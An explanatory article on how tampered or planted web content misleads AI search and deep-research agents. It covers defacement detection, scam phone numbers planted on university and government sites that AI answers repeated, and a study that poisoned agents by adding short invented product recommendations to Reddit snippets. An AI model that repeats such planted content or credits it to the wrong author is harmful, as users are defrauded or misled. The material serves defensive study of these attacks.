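# Recognizing Tampered Web Sources in AI Retrieval and Attributing Their Content Correctly

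## How a web page reaches a model and where its text can change

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software first fetches documents, then gives their text to a language model, which answers the user's question. A search agent is an AI system that runs its own web searches, reads pages and writes an answer, and a deep-research agent is one that writes long reports with citations. According to *DeepTRACE* (2025), an audit of deep-research agents, traditional RAG systems run a fixed pipeline, while these agents search, read and search again.

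All of these systems depend on attribution, which means stating who wrote or said something. Readers trust an answer partly because it names a source they trust. But the text that a system fetches may differ from what its author published, because an intruder, a commenter, a copier, an archive or the site itself has changed it. The system can then quote the page exactly and still credit the wrong person. Catching this error requires knowing the text's provenance, which covers where it came from, who wrote it and what has happened to it since. RAND's *Data Provenance*, a guide for people who build AI systems, repeats a forensics firm's list of checks for digital documents, which includes metadata, digital signatures and hashes (short codes that change if the file changes), but very little of this information reaches a model.

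### An essay with one false paragraph

In March 2024 Ilse Warrender, an invented writer, publishes a nine-paragraph essay called "Keep the Ferry" on a personal site. The essay argues that the council of Port Ansel, a town that is also invented, should keep paying for the ferry across its bay. The sixth paragraph describes the winter passengers, mostly schoolchildren and hospital patients with no other way across. Two years later an intruder gets into the site and replaces that paragraph with: "Passenger numbers have fallen by a third since 2019. Having seen the figures, I now think the council should let the ferry go." The byline, title, date and other eight paragraphs are unchanged.

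Someone then asks a search agent what local writers think about the ferry. A careless answer reads, "Ilse Warrender, who once defended the ferry, now thinks the council should let it go." It links to the essay and quotes the second sentence word for word, but wrongly attributes it to Warrender.

A page's host is the site that serves it. Here that is Warrender's own site, but newspapers and blogging companies often host other people's writing. The named author is the person or body that the page credits, so Warrender is still the named author of a paragraph she has never seen. A contributor is someone else who adds text with the site's permission, such as a reader who leaves a comment. Inserted text is any passage that the named author did not write. A tampered page is one whose text somebody has changed without the named author's consent.

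### From the author to the search results

Warrender types the essay into publishing software on a server, probably one that belongs to a hosting company. The hosting company's staff, anyone with the site's password, or an intruder who finds a flaw in the software can change the text there. Later visitors receive the current text, and nothing on the page marks the sixth paragraph as newer than the rest unless the site keeps a public edit history, as many wikis do.

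The server may not answer visitors directly, either. The RFC Editor's *HTTP Semantics*, the standard for the protocol that carries web pages, describes gateways, which are machines that answer in a site's place and forward requests to its servers. Content delivery networks use gateways to keep copies of popular sites close to their readers. A gateway's operator could also alter the essay, and the visitor would see the same address. According to the standard, such intermediaries are only as trustworthy as the people and policies behind them.

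Next, a search engine copies the page into its index. When the page matches a query, the engine shows a snippet, the short description under the title. According to Google's *Control your snippets in search results*, Google creates snippets automatically, mainly from the page's content, but sometimes uses the meta description, a summary that the site supplies in the page's code. An intruder could therefore edit the meta description to change what searchers read without touching the visible essay. The date next to a result is also weak evidence, since Google describes it as an estimate of when the page was published or updated.

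A search agent may read only the search results. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the documentation for the search function of its Claude models, each result contains the page's address, its title, its content, and the time of the site's last update. Results have no author field, so the model sees Warrender's name only if it appears in the title or the text. If a snippet comes from the sixth paragraph, the model gets the intruder's two sentences without the eight paragraphs that suggest the opposite.

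### Fetching the page and extracting its text

To read more than the search results, an agent opens the page. OpenAI's reasoning models can search, open a page, and find text within it. The page an agent opens may be a stored copy. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers a fetch operation that reads pages from Amazon's cache. OpenAI's tool uses live pages by default, but developers can restrict it to cached or indexed ones. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* also caches pages, and Anthropic warns that the copy may not be the latest version.

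If a cache stored the essay before the intrusion, the agent reads Warrender's real paragraph. A copy stored later can keep the false paragraph appearing in answers even after Warrender has repaired the site, and a reader who follows the link will find nothing wrong. Anthropic's tool returns a retrieval time with each page, which at least gives an investigator a starting point.

The text an agent receives also depends on how it fetches the page, so two agents can get different text from the same address without any tampering. *Deep Research Agents* (2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes agents that call a search service's API from agents that operate a browser. The company Manus built a browser agent that scrolls, clicks and runs the page's scripts. Anthropic's fetch tool does not support pages that scripts assemble in the browser. In *Key Findings for Claude's Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted*,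 the tester rhyannonjoy tried it on a long tutorial of that kind and got back only the title, a preview notice and a placeholder for a menu.

Software then strips out the page's code and leaves plain text or Markdown, a simple notation for headings and links. Outside companies may do this work. To test models without built-in web access, *ReportBench* (2025), a benchmark for deep-research agents, used one outside service for Google results and another to convert pages to Markdown. Either service could have dropped or changed a line. Extraction also removes much of the layout that helps a human reader tell an essay from an advertisement or a comment box. Menus remain, however, and take up space. When rhyannonjoy set a limit of 5,000 tokens (pieces of words), the text ended among the navigation links, before the tutorial began.

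Some tools put a second model between the page and the main model. An unofficial guide on Mintlify describes a fetch tool for Claude in which a small AI model reads the page and returns only its response to a prompt. The main model then works from a paraphrase, which may already credit Warrender with the change of mind. In the newer version of Anthropic's own fetch tool, the model can write code that first filters out whatever seems irrelevant, which could easily include the byline or a correction at the foot of the page.

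### The model's context and the citation

The text that survives goes into the model's context, where the model can draw on it while writing. It may be a small part of the page. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), another benchmark for these agents, gave models five documents per search and, to save money, cut each one to its first 512 tokens. For 86.5% of the questions, at least one relevant document still contained the answer after the cut. So the opening of a document is usually enough to answer a question, but it is a poor basis for judging whether a later passage fits with the rest.

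With longer extracts, the model has to work out where the essay, the site's menu and the readers' comments each end. *DeepResearch-Slice* (2026) observes that research agents typically take in each retrieved page as a single block.

The model then writes its answer and attaches citations. A citation from OpenAI's tool contains the address, the title and a location. One from Anthropic's search tool contains the address, the title and up to 150 characters of the cited text. Neither has a field for the author. When an answer contains the words "Warrender thinks", the model has supplied the name itself. It most likely took the name from the byline and assumed that the byline covers everything on the page. The error in the Warrender case comes entirely from that assumption.

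When a RAG system searches a developer's own collection, the developer supplies each document's source and title. Anthropic explains that citations include these labels, so if the developer mislabels a file, its citations will be mislabelled too.

Citations can also be wrong when nobody has tampered with the page. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, reports an analysis in which one in nine claims had no support in the cited source. Comparing the claim with the page exposes that kind of error, but it would not expose the problem with the Warrender quotation, because the quotation matches the page.

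### What HTTPS proves

HTTPS is the encrypted form of the web's transfer protocol. Browsers have long marked it with a padlock beside the address.

1. The site's operator gets a certificate from a certification authority, which first checks that the applicant controls the domain. It may, for example, issue a random value for the applicant to place in the domain's DNS record (DNS is the directory that links names to machines). Google (2025) describes how the industry is retiring 11 older methods, such as checks by email, phone and post, with the full benefit due by March 2028.
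2. When a browser or a fetch tool connects, the server shows that it holds the private key belonging to the certificate. The visitor's software checks that the certificate covers the name in the address and that it traces back to an authority the software trusts.
3. The two machines protect everything they exchange, so that nobody on the network between them can read it or alter it unnoticed.

A visitor therefore learns which domain answered and that nobody changed the text in transit. The certificate doesn't show what happened to the text before it was sent. Aas (2015), writing on behalf of the certification authority Let's Encrypt, explained in *The CA's Role in Fighting Phishing and Malware* that a basic certificate ties a key to a domain and conveys "nothing else about a site's content or who runs it".

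Once the intruder has rewritten the sixth paragraph, Warrender's server encrypts the false version and delivers it intact. Under the HTTP standard, this still counts as an "authoritative response", which means only that the server responsible for the address chose it. If the site is behind a gateway, the visitor's secure connection ends at the gateway, and the gateway's operator can use any protocol between the gateway and the site. Servers also attach labels that help software decide whether a stored copy is out of date, but the RFC Editor states that these labels do not guard against malicious changes.

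A model is even further removed from the certificate check. The fetch tool does the checking, though the standard lets automated software offer a setting that turns it off. The model receives an address that begins with "https". It would be a mistake to infer much from that prefix, and people make the same mistake. Google's Chrome team, quoted by Search Engine Journal, said its 2021 research found that only 11% of participants correctly understood the lock icon, and that nearly all phishing sites use HTTPS.

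### Kinds of alteration

Each of the following can happen on a site with a valid certificate:

- An intruder defaces a site, replacing its content with something that visitors will usually notice.
- An intruder plants a passage in a page and leaves the rest alone, as in the Warrender essay.
- A visitor adds user-generated content, such as a comment, a forum reply or a wiki edit, and an AI system reads it as the named author's text.
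- A site practises cloaking, which means serving different content to different visitors in order to mislead some of them.
- Somebody places an instruction to AI systems in material that they will read, a technique known as indirect prompt injection.
- An archive alters a snapshot, its copy of a page as it stood at a stated time.
- A copier republishes an article with changes, or sets up a clone site that imitates another organisation's site and passes for it.
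- A site's operator rewrites an article after publication without the author's consent.

### Three questions about one passage

Three questions about a passage are separate: whether the named author published it, who wrote it, and whether it is true. They are easy to treat as one because, on an ordinary page by a careful author, the author wrote and published the text and it is true. On Warrender's page, answering one question does not settle the others. Suppose that the third paragraph contains an honest mistake, the fifth quotes the harbour master, and a reader has left a comment at the bottom.

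| Passage | Did Warrender publish it? | Who wrote it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third paragraph: the ferry first sailed in 1921 (it was 1912) | Yes | Warrender | No |
| Fifth paragraph: storms stopped the ferry on nine days last winter | Yes | The harbour master | Yes |
| Sixth paragraph: passenger numbers have fallen by a third | No | The intruder | Yes |
| Sixth paragraph: Warrender wants the council to let the ferry go | No | The intruder | No |
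| Comment: the last boat leaves at six | No | A reader | Yes |

The sixth paragraph shows why an agent needs to check a text's origin as well as its facts. An agent that looks up the council's passenger figures will find the paragraph's first sentence correct. It may then trust the second sentence more and report Warrender's supposed change of mind with greater confidence. With the third paragraph, an agent could make the opposite error and take the wrong date as a sign of tampering, when the mistake is Warrender's own.

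Provenance uncertainty is doubt about who wrote a text or whether it has been changed, and resolving it requires its own evidence. The council's figures can settle how many people take the ferry, but to learn whether Warrender gave up on the ferry, an agent would need an older copy of the essay, a digital signature Warrender made over the text, or word from Warrender. Without any of these, the agent can still report that the sentence appears under Warrender's name and that its origin is in doubt.

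## Hacked pages: defaced home pages and planted scam phone numbers

Most defacers want visitors to see their changes. *Meerkat* (Borgolte, Kruegel and Vigna, 2015) gives the example of the Keighley Cougars, an English rugby club whose home page in November 2014 displayed a message supporting the terrorist group Islamic State. Researchers have built defacement detectors for about two decades, mainly to warn site owners.

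A search agent has a harder time recognizing a hacked page than the site's owner does, because it is usually reading the page for the first time and doesn't know what it looked like before. It also has to deal with less noticeable tampering, in which an intruder leaves the home page alone and plants a file with a false phone number elsewhere on the site.

### Comparing a page with a trusted copy

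An owner can keep a trusted copy of a page, called a baseline, and compare the live page with it. The simplest method, according to *The Chameleon Attack* (2020), is a checksum comparison. The owner stores a hash of the trusted copy, and a monitor later fetches the live page, computes its hash and raises an alarm if the two hashes differ. This check would have caught the false paragraph in the Warrender essay the first time it ran.

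A hash check would also have raised an alarm if Warrender had corrected the date of the ferry's first sailing, or if a reader had left a comment. A different hash shows that a page changed, but not what changed or who changed it. On a page with rotating advertisements, the check would raise an alarm on almost every visit.

A finer comparison uses the page's text and structure. Browsers turn a page's code into a tree, called the DOM tree, in which an article contains paragraphs and a paragraph contains links. Software can compare the old and new trees, skip the branch that holds the advertisements and identify the sixth paragraph as the one that changed. Somebody still has to decide how much change should trigger an alarm. The intruder replaced one of Warrender's nine paragraphs, so a monitor that ignores changes to less than a fifth of the text would have missed the replacement. Zagi, Digdo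 and Shalannanda (2025), in *Just Dork and Crawl*, a study of hacked Indonesian websites, note that checksums and tree comparisons work on static pages but struggle with changing content and require a lot of resources at scale.

Most commercial monitoring products watch the files on the web server, as Borgolte and colleagues explain. An intruder can avoid them by changing the database from which the server builds its pages, or by pointing the site's domain name at another machine. Visitors then see the defacement even though the files haven't changed. A monitor that checks only known pages can also miss a new file, because it has no earlier version to compare it with.

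A search agent rarely has a baseline to compare a page against. It may find an older copy in a cache or an archive and see that the text has changed since then. But authors revise their own work, so the change alone wouldn't show that an intruder was responsible.

### Meerkat and the look of a defaced page

Other detectors analyze a page in its current state. *The Chameleon Attack* distinguishes signature-based detection, which looks for known marks of an attack, from anomaly-based detection, which looks for departures from what is normal. An anomaly detector may therefore still have to learn what is normal for each site. Goldrake, an early monitor of this type, needed that knowledge. It missed 27% of the defacements in a test on 20 defacements and 11 legitimate sites.

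Meerkat, which Borgolte and colleagues built at the University of California, Santa Barbara, needs only a site's address. It looks at a picture of the page, much as a human analyst would, and ignores the code. The team had 9,258,176 defacements from Zone-H, an archive whose staff check each report by hand, and 2,554,905 presumably clean sites from public lists of the most popular websites. The system works as follows:

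1. A browser without a display loads the page, runs its scripts and takes a screenshot of 1600 by 900 pixels.
2. For training, software cuts one window of 160 by 160 pixels from each screenshot. It picks the position at random, favouring the centre, so that an attacker can't predict which part of the page the system will learn from.
3. The first part of a neural network, a stacked autoencoder, learns to compress these windows into a smaller set of visual features.
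4. The second part learns from labelled examples whether a window with given features comes from a defaced site or a legitimate one.
5. To check a new page, the system slides the window across the whole screenshot, starting from the centre. It raises an alarm if any window looks defaced.

When the researchers examined the network, they found it had learned to recognize the logos of well-known hacker groups, bright red or green text on black, and Latin letters mixed with Arabic or Cyrillic ones. It had also learned "leetspeak", in which digits replace letters, and misspellings such as "greats to" for "greets to". It worked entirely from pixels, so it learned the misspellings as shapes.

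The team tested Meerkat in three ways. They first split the data at random, training on nine tenths and testing on the rest. Then they split it by the person who reported each defacement, which roughly simulates a hacker group absent from the training data. Finally, they trained it on data from December 2012 to December 2013 and tested it on the first months of 2014, with and without a monthly update.

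| Test | Defacements detected | Legitimate sites wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 97.9% | 1.0% |
| Unfamiliar reporters | 97.9% | 1.5% |
| Later months, with updates | 98.3–98.8% | 1.2–1.4% |
| Later months, without updates | 97.6–98.6% | 1.4–2.8% |

Some of the alarms counted as false may have been correct, since more than 191,000 of the "legitimate" sites had been defaced at some point. In the random split, 99.7% of alarms were correct, but the data contained more than three defaced sites for every legitimate one. The figure would be much lower on the open web, where defacement is rare.

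A more serious limit is that most of the reports to Zone-H came from the defacers themselves, who wanted an audience. An intruder who hopes to go unnoticed has no reason to add a logo or green text on black, so the detection rates are poor evidence of how often that kind of intruder would be detected.

Borgolte and colleagues acknowledged that no detector of the time, including their own Meerkat, could catch "tiny defacements", such as a change to one newspaper article by somebody who dislikes it. They thought this mattered little in practice because such changes were scarce "or they are rarely noticed", and because most defacers wanted to embarrass the owner in public. It is hard to tell whether tiny defacements were scarce or just unnoticed, though, because a successful one would be missing from the records.

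The change to the Warrender essay is so small that a screenshot would look almost the same before and after the intrusion. The Meerkat team wrote that a detector would have to understand a page's meaning to catch such a change. Language models can now do a good deal of that, but it may not help much here because the false paragraph is fluent and on topic, and writers sometimes change their minds.

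### Later detectors and hidden advertising

Meerkat is now more than ten years old, but the main reported figures have barely changed since. In their review of the field, Zagi and colleagues cite accuracies of 89–93% for traditional machine learning, up to 99% for a Bi-LSTM neural network, and 97.5% for a system that combines text with screenshots, with a false alarm rate of 1.5%. These figures come from separate studies, so they don't show which method is best. Accuracy also drops when the pages differ from those in the training data.

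The intruders' aims have changed more. In a promotional defacement, an intruder adds advertising to a respectable site so that search engines will rank the advertised site higher. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021) built a detector for this type of defacement, described in *Scalable Detection of Promotional Website Defacements in Black Hat SEO Campaigns*. Black hat SEO (search engine optimisation) means breaking search engines' rules to make pages rank higher. They designed the detector for Chinese pages, and their early experiments showed that it could also work on English ones.

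Zagi and colleagues measured the practice in Indonesia, where gambling is illegal. For 30 days in May and June 2025, they used search engines to look for gambling words on Indonesian domains, then counted those words on each page they found. They confirmed that 346 of 453 suspicious pages had been defaced. The defaced pages were on 147 websites, 104 of which had academic or government domains.

None of the pages carried a "hacked by" message. On more than a hundred sites, a visitor would have seen nothing wrong because the page's styling hid the gambling text or placed it far off-screen, where search engine crawlers could still read it. A detector that relies on screenshots would miss this text, but a tool that extracts text for a language model might pass it on as if it were part of the visible page.

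Repairs were slow and often didn't last. The median page took 33 hours to first appear clean, and 13% took more than a week. Gambling text later returned to 150 of the 346 pages. These times are rough because the crawler could also count an unreachable page as clean. One page cycled between hacked and clean 112 times within the month, which looks more like an unreliable server than 112 repairs.

Even a short defacement can reach many people. In 2011, the website of the Telegraph, a British newspaper, was defaced for about three hours. Borgolte and colleagues estimate that more than half a million people saw the defacement.

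### Phone numbers on trusted sites

Scammers use the same quiet approach to spread false support numbers. They put a PDF on a university or government site, give it a title that resembles a customer's question, and repeat a company's name next to a phone number they control. They then post similar text on forums and review sites. When someone asks an AI system how to call the company, it may find these files and present the number as the official one. If the company is an airline, for example, the scammer who answers offers to change the caller's booking, then asks for card details or charges far more than the airline would.

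Unlike in the Warrender case, nobody has changed an existing page. A scammer wrote the file and a university hosts it, but the assistant credits the number to the airline.

It isn't always clear that anyone broke into these sites. Security companies usually describe them as compromised, meaning hacked. But ZeroFox's *SEO Poisoning Is Abusing LLMs* (2025) advises universities and government bodies to add logins or bot protection to their document upload forms, which suggests some sites let anybody upload a file. Such a file would be user-generated content, like a comment on a genuine page, even though its address looks like that of an official publication.

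ZeroFox, which sells threat intelligence, published its findings in July 2025. Aurascape, which sells tools for controlling how companies use AI, announced a similar discovery that December. Graphika, a company that investigates online campaigns, found the same method in scams aimed at users of the payment services Apple Pay, Venmo and Cash App.

| Company | Where it found false numbers | AI answers that repeated them | Evidence it presents |
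|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroFox | University and government sites, a help-page service, Goodreads | An AI answer on Google's search site | Pictures of Bing results, of a file on a University of Texas site, and of a Google answer with the same number |
| Aurascape | Government and university sites, WordPress blogs, YouTube descriptions, Yelp reviews | Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, for Emirates | The question about Emirates and descriptions of the answers |
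| Graphika | PDFs on 14 "likely compromised" sites, some of them local government and university pages | An AI Overview, for Apple Pay | A description of the answer and three phone numbers |

AI Overviews are the summaries that Google shows above its search results. Perplexity is an AI search engine. Aurascape also reports that a question about booking a British Airways flight produced the same false number as the question about Emirates. Aurascape's announcement doesn't name the assistant in the Emirates case, but Gizmodo, a technology news site, identifies it as Perplexity.

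These few well-documented answers are good evidence that AI systems have given out scammers' numbers, but not of how often they do so. The three companies describe individual answers and don't say how many questions they asked or how many answers were correct. ZeroFox writes that it repeated its result with other numbers and brands, but doesn't list the attempts. It also names Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot as vulnerable, although the only AI answer it shows comes from Google's search site.

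All three companies profit when organisations worry about this kind of threat. Graphika ends its account by inviting readers to book a product demonstration. Aurascape says it believes it found the first real campaign of this kind, but ZeroFox had described one five months earlier and rated it low in criticality.

Aurascape found that in several tests, the assistants gave the airline's real number but also drew on pages that contained scam numbers. A tester who checks only the final answer would count these as successes. Checking the cited pages would reveal the problem before it leads to a wrong number.

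Some evidence of harm comes from outside these companies. OECD's *Google AI Overviews Directs Users to Scam Phone Numbers* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, records that callers lost money and found unauthorised charges. The entry's summary is AI-generated, so it is useful for finding the original cases but shouldn't count as further confirmation of them. Security Boulevard's *AI Overviews Rife With Scam Phone Numbers* (March 2026) describes the problem as continuing.

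### Attempts to repeat the results

After Aurascape's announcement, Gizmodo ran quick tests and couldn't get a false number. Perplexity refused to give any number for Emirates. Its response included a warning that numbers in search results and PDFs were often spam, and a recommendation to use the airline's own website. Perplexity may have fixed the problem after the publicity, or the reporter may have received one of its better answers by chance.

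In September 2026, Israeli researchers made a larger claim about a campaign they call Dark Sourcery. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские эксперты* (2026), a Russian-language news report, repeats their finding that scammers had targeted 374 brands, including Delta, Lufthansa, Chase and Wells Fargo. It also reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and AI Overviews sometimes present a scammer's phone number or link as the company's own. It does not show how many of the targeted brands an assistant gave a wrong answer for. NEWSru.co.il took the figure of 374 from another outlet, Israel Defense, so the two articles are not independent evidence for it.

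The researchers contacted Google and OpenAI. According to NEWSru.co.il, Google replied that such misinformation falls outside its programme for reporting security flaws. OpenAI closed the report because the results were not reliably reproducible, as a language model's answers vary.

This is a reasonable objection to any estimate of frequency, but an irregular fault can still be harmful. Suppose an assistant gives the scammer's number in 5% of its answers. If each answer is independent, a tester who asks five times has a 77% chance (0.95 to the fifth power) of never seeing the number, and would have to ask 59 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If 10,000 customers asked the same question, about 500 would get the scammer's number.

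### Why a trusted domain is weak evidence about one file

Only certain institutions can register a .gov or .edu address, so the address is useful evidence about who runs a site. But a large university has thousands of people who can publish on its site, and it may have upload forms open to anyone. The domain's reputation comes mostly from pages that staff wrote and checked, and staff may not have checked a file that appeared in a shared folder yesterday.

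How much a domain's reputation counts also depends on the claim. A university is an excellent source for its own term dates because it sets them. It has no special knowledge of an airline's phone number and little reason to publish one, but a scammer has good reason to plant a fake one there, because people trust the domain and search engines tend to rank it highly. A reader should therefore be more suspicious when an airline's "official" hotline appears in a university file.

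ZeroFox claims that Gemini and Copilot score sources by their domain and rate .gov and .edu addresses more highly, but it doesn't present a test. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, studied a related question experimentally. They gave 13 open-weight language models (models that anybody can download) two tables that disagreed about one fact, such as the birth date of an invented person, and asked which value was right. They first left the tables without sources, then credited each table to an invented government agency, newspaper, private person or social media user. For each pair of tables, they calculated

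source preference = P(A, with sources) − P(A, without sources)

where P(A) is the probability that the model assigns to the answer in table A. If a model gives that answer a probability of 50% at first and 70% once table A comes from a government agency and table B from a social media user, the preference is 0.2 in favour of the agency. The researchers presented every pair in both orders, because models tend to favour an option for its position alone.

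Overall, the models preferred governments to newspapers, and newspapers to private people and social media users. Eleven of the 13 preferred both governments and newspapers to either kind of individual. The order could reverse when Schuster and colleagues repeated the information from a less credible source. Further training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while preserving at least 72.5% of the original preferences.

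Scam campaigns exploit both of these tendencies by placing files on government sites and repeating the phone number elsewhere. Training a model to resist repetition while keeping its trust in governments would solve only half of the problem, because a file on a hacked government site would still gain credibility from the government's name.

The experiment is limited evidence about today's search agents because its models are older and weaker than current ones, its sources were identified by name instead of web address, and the researchers supplied both tables directly. In a real search, ranking may leave the airline's own page out of the results before the model can compare sources.

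### Why ten pages can count as one witness

Frank on Fraud's *AI Search Poisoning*, an article about Aurascape's research, reports that Google's AI answer about Emirates cited ten sources and that hackers or scammers had manipulated all of them. Some looked like government and university sites. A reader would probably have felt safer seeing ten citations than seeing one.

Agreement between sources is persuasive because separate people are unlikely to make the same mistake. Suppose a page gives a wrong number one time in ten. If two people wrote their pages independently, both would be wrong one time in a hundred. For ten independent pages, the chance falls to one in ten billion, and even then they would probably give different wrong numbers. But if one scammer put the same number on all ten pages, the chance that all ten are wrong is the same as for one page, so the other nine add no evidence.

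An agent should therefore count independent origins, not pages. This is hard because agreement on the number proves little either way. Ten legitimate websites that had correctly copied an airline's main number would also match. Cyjax, another security company, found the same phone number on all the fake airline-support pages it had identified and treated this as a key sign of a single campaign. That inference works for an investigator who already knows the number is false, but an agent still looking for the right number can't use it in the same way.

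Similarities unrelated to whether the phone number is correct are better evidence that pages share a source. Independent writers have no reason to share an odd sentence, an unusual layout or a spelling mistake. Graphika found identical favicons (the small icons in a browser tab) on different hacked sites, and the icons didn't match the sites' names. ZeroFox found dozens of PDFs on the University of Michigan's shared drive, all from the previous 24 hours, with false contact details for companies in several industries. Editors of old manuscripts similarly group copies by shared errors, since scribes who copied correctly would agree whether or not they worked from the same book.

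A phone number isn't independent or trustworthy just because it is old. Graphika traced the number in its Apple Pay case to nearly identical scams from November 2016 or earlier.

The same reasoning applies to news about these campaigns. The articles by Gizmodo and Frank on Fraud both rely on Aurascape for their account of the false answers, so they and Aurascape's announcement count as one source. Gizmodo's own test is separate evidence, and it had the opposite result. The investigations by ZeroFox and Graphika are stronger confirmation because each company presents its own examples.

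### Signals that need no baseline

An agent without an older copy of the page can still look for several warning signs, though each can be absent from a hacked page or present on a genuine one.

- The topic doesn't belong on the site. ZeroFox found fake contact details on the sites of an Alzheimer's research centre and a state gambling regulator. This signal is much weaker on newspapers and forums, which cover every subject, and a university travel office may have good reason to list airline numbers. It also misses false text that suits its surroundings, such as the paragraph about Warrender's ferry. Simple keyword searches make their own mistakes: Zagi and colleagues wrongly flagged 60 pages because their search for "bet" also matched "between" and "beta".

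- The file is in an upload folder or on a shared drive. WordPress, the publishing software behind many of the affected sites, normally stores such files in a folder called "uploads", so the address often gives this away. Staff put genuine reports and forms in the same folder, however. An intruder with full access can also write on an ordinary page, whose address would look normal.

- The same wording appears on unrelated domains. A distinctive sentence on a university site, a book forum and a review page probably has a single author. But honest organisations also repeat press releases and standard notices. Scammers can use a language model to reword each copy, and an agent that fetches only a few results may never see two copies side by side.

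- The page seems designed to be copied into an answer. One page that Cyjax examined, which targeted Singapore Airlines customers, contained the scam number nine times. Genuine help pages also use questions as headings and repeat their numbers, so this is only a reason to look further. A mismatched favicon would be more telling, but text extraction usually removes it.

- The text is invisible in a browser. To notice this, an agent must display the page as well as read its code. Honest sites hide text too, for example in folded menus and in answers that open with a click. The planted PDFs usually don't hide anything, because the scammers want people to read them as well.

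- The company's own site disagrees. Aurascape and the Dark Sourcery researchers both recommend this check, and it is the strongest of the six because the airline decides which numbers are its own. An agent has to reach the real site and not an imitation of it. Even there, a different number may be harmless, as airlines have separate lines for different countries and services, and some companies publish no number at all. An intruder could also have changed the company's page. If the number isn't there, the agent can give the address of the official contact page and explain that it could not confirm the number it found elsewhere.

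## A short comment added to a genuine page

Many popular sites let anybody add text, so a scammer can reach AI systems without breaking into a site. Visitors write nearly everything on Reddit, a collection of discussion forums called subreddits, and they can edit most Wikipedia articles. Such user-generated content doesn't make a page tampered, because the site allows the addition and nobody has changed another person's words. But an agent may still attribute one visitor's words to the page as a whole.

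Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, added short recommendations of invented products to the text of genuine pages and counted how often deep-research agents repeated them. One agent's report named SilverPath, an invented dating app for divorced men over 50, as the top choice and cited a Reddit thread. The added text looked like an ordinary user's opinion and contained no instructions to an AI system.

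### How the researchers changed the pages

The team collected 230 questions that were likely to bring up forum pages and for which a false answer could do harm. They had a language model reword each one ten times, then drew 11 topics at random, with 176 questions in all. The topics included cancelling Comcast's Xfinity internet service, finding Mexican food near Austin and choosing a cryptocurrency. The results therefore apply to topics on which people often consult forums, not to web searches in general.

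They tested three systems whose code is open:

- STORM researches a topic from three perspectives, searches several times for each, and writes a report from everything it has found.
- Co-STORM stages a conversation between several AI "experts". Whatever they cite goes into a shared store of notes, the knowledge base, from which the system writes its report.
- OmniThink builds a tree of subtopics, then picks the three passages closest in meaning to each section of the report.

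All three searched Google through an outside service and wrote with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Current models are much stronger and might be more likely to discount a product that only one commenter mentions.

The researchers left the live web unchanged and wrote software that sat between each agent and the search service. When the results included a page they had chosen as a target, the software added the extra text to that page's entry before the agent saw it. If the search didn't find the page, the software added nothing.

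In the main tests the agents saw only search snippets of about 25 words, because Reddit blocks the simple downloads that these systems use. The added comment was about 13 words long, roughly a third of the text an agent received from the page. The tests favor the attacker in one respect, because a real comment would have to survive moderation and enter the search engine's index, and the engine would then have to choose it for the snippet. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how long such comments survive. The snippet tests measure what an agent does with a planted comment after receiving it.

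### Recurrence, exposure, citation and mention

Someone who plants a comment can't know how a stranger will phrase a question, so the method works only if the same page keeps turning up. The researchers call a page recurring if an agent retrieves it for at least two different questions on the same topic. Each system retrieved recurring user-generated pages in at least 10 of the 11 topics. STORM, which searches most widely, had 163 of them and retrieved one page for 16 different questions. Recurrence was common for cancelling Xfinity and rare for weight-loss supplements, where health authorities' pages probably dominate the results.

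User-generated pages made up 17–23% of everything the agents retrieved. But 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, a news report on the study, states that agents cite such content in roughly half of all queries. That claim seems to be based on the most frequently retrieved page, which appeared for up to 48% of the questions on its topic.

Reddit supplied 54–71% of the user-generated pages. Wikipedia was one of five smaller platforms that together supplied less than 9%. The paper discusses both, but its experiments provide good evidence about Reddit and little about Wikipedia.

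The researchers used three further measures:

- Exposure is the share of runs in which the search returned at least one altered page, with the added text.
- Citation is the share of reports that cite an altered page.
- Mention is the share of reports that contain the invented product's name.

They are related by

Pr[mention] = Pr[exposure] × Pr[mention | exposure]

where the last term is the probability of a mention given that exposure has occurred. Normally the right-hand side would need a second term for reports that mention the product without exposure. Here that term is zero, because the researchers made up the names and no unexposed report contained one.

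Suppose exposure is 0.60 and the mention rate given exposure is 0.45. Out of 100 questions, 60 lead the agent to the altered page, and 27 of those produce a report that names the product. The overall mention rate is therefore 0.60 × 0.45 = 0.27. Using 45% as the risk for an ordinary question would overstate it by two thirds.

This mistake is easy to make with the study's main result. The paper's introduction gives 38–51% as the mention rate given exposure when one page is altered. The revised version's abstract describes the same range as the share of reports that cite the text. The results table supports the introduction, and the overall mention rates are lower, at 22–37%. In Indicator's *How to poison AI research agents*, Triedman put success at 20–40%, which fits the overall rates.

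### Results for snippets

The team altered the user-generated page that recurred most, the top three such pages, or every page in one section of a site, such as a subreddit.

| System | Pages altered | Exposure | Citation, given exposure | Mention, given exposure | Mention, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | One | 60.6% | 100% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| Co-STORM | Three | 66.1% | 100% | 61.9% | 40.9% |
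| Co-STORM | Whole section | 66.7% | 100% | 61.0% | 40.7% |
| STORM | One | 76.2% | 72.5% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| STORM | Three | 87.5% | 73.8% | 52.4% | 45.8% |
| STORM | Whole section | 90.3% | 80.8% | 56.9% | 51.4% |
| OmniThink | One | 57.4% | 60.0% | 37.8% | 21.7% |
| OmniThink | Three | 78.7% | 66.7% | 41.7% | 32.8% |
| OmniThink | Whole section | 86.4% | 46.2% | 23.1% | 20.0% |

Co-STORM cited the altered page in every exposed run because it adds each snippet to its notes without filtering. OmniThink resisted best because it keeps only the passages closest to the section it is writing. Altering a whole section of a site instead of one page raised OmniThink's exposure by 29 points, but its overall mention rate fell slightly, so an attacker needs to do more than get a comment in front of an agent.

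Mentions are also a rough measure of harm, because a report would count even if it included a warning that no trace of SilverPath could be found. All the examples in the paper present the invented product favourably, though.

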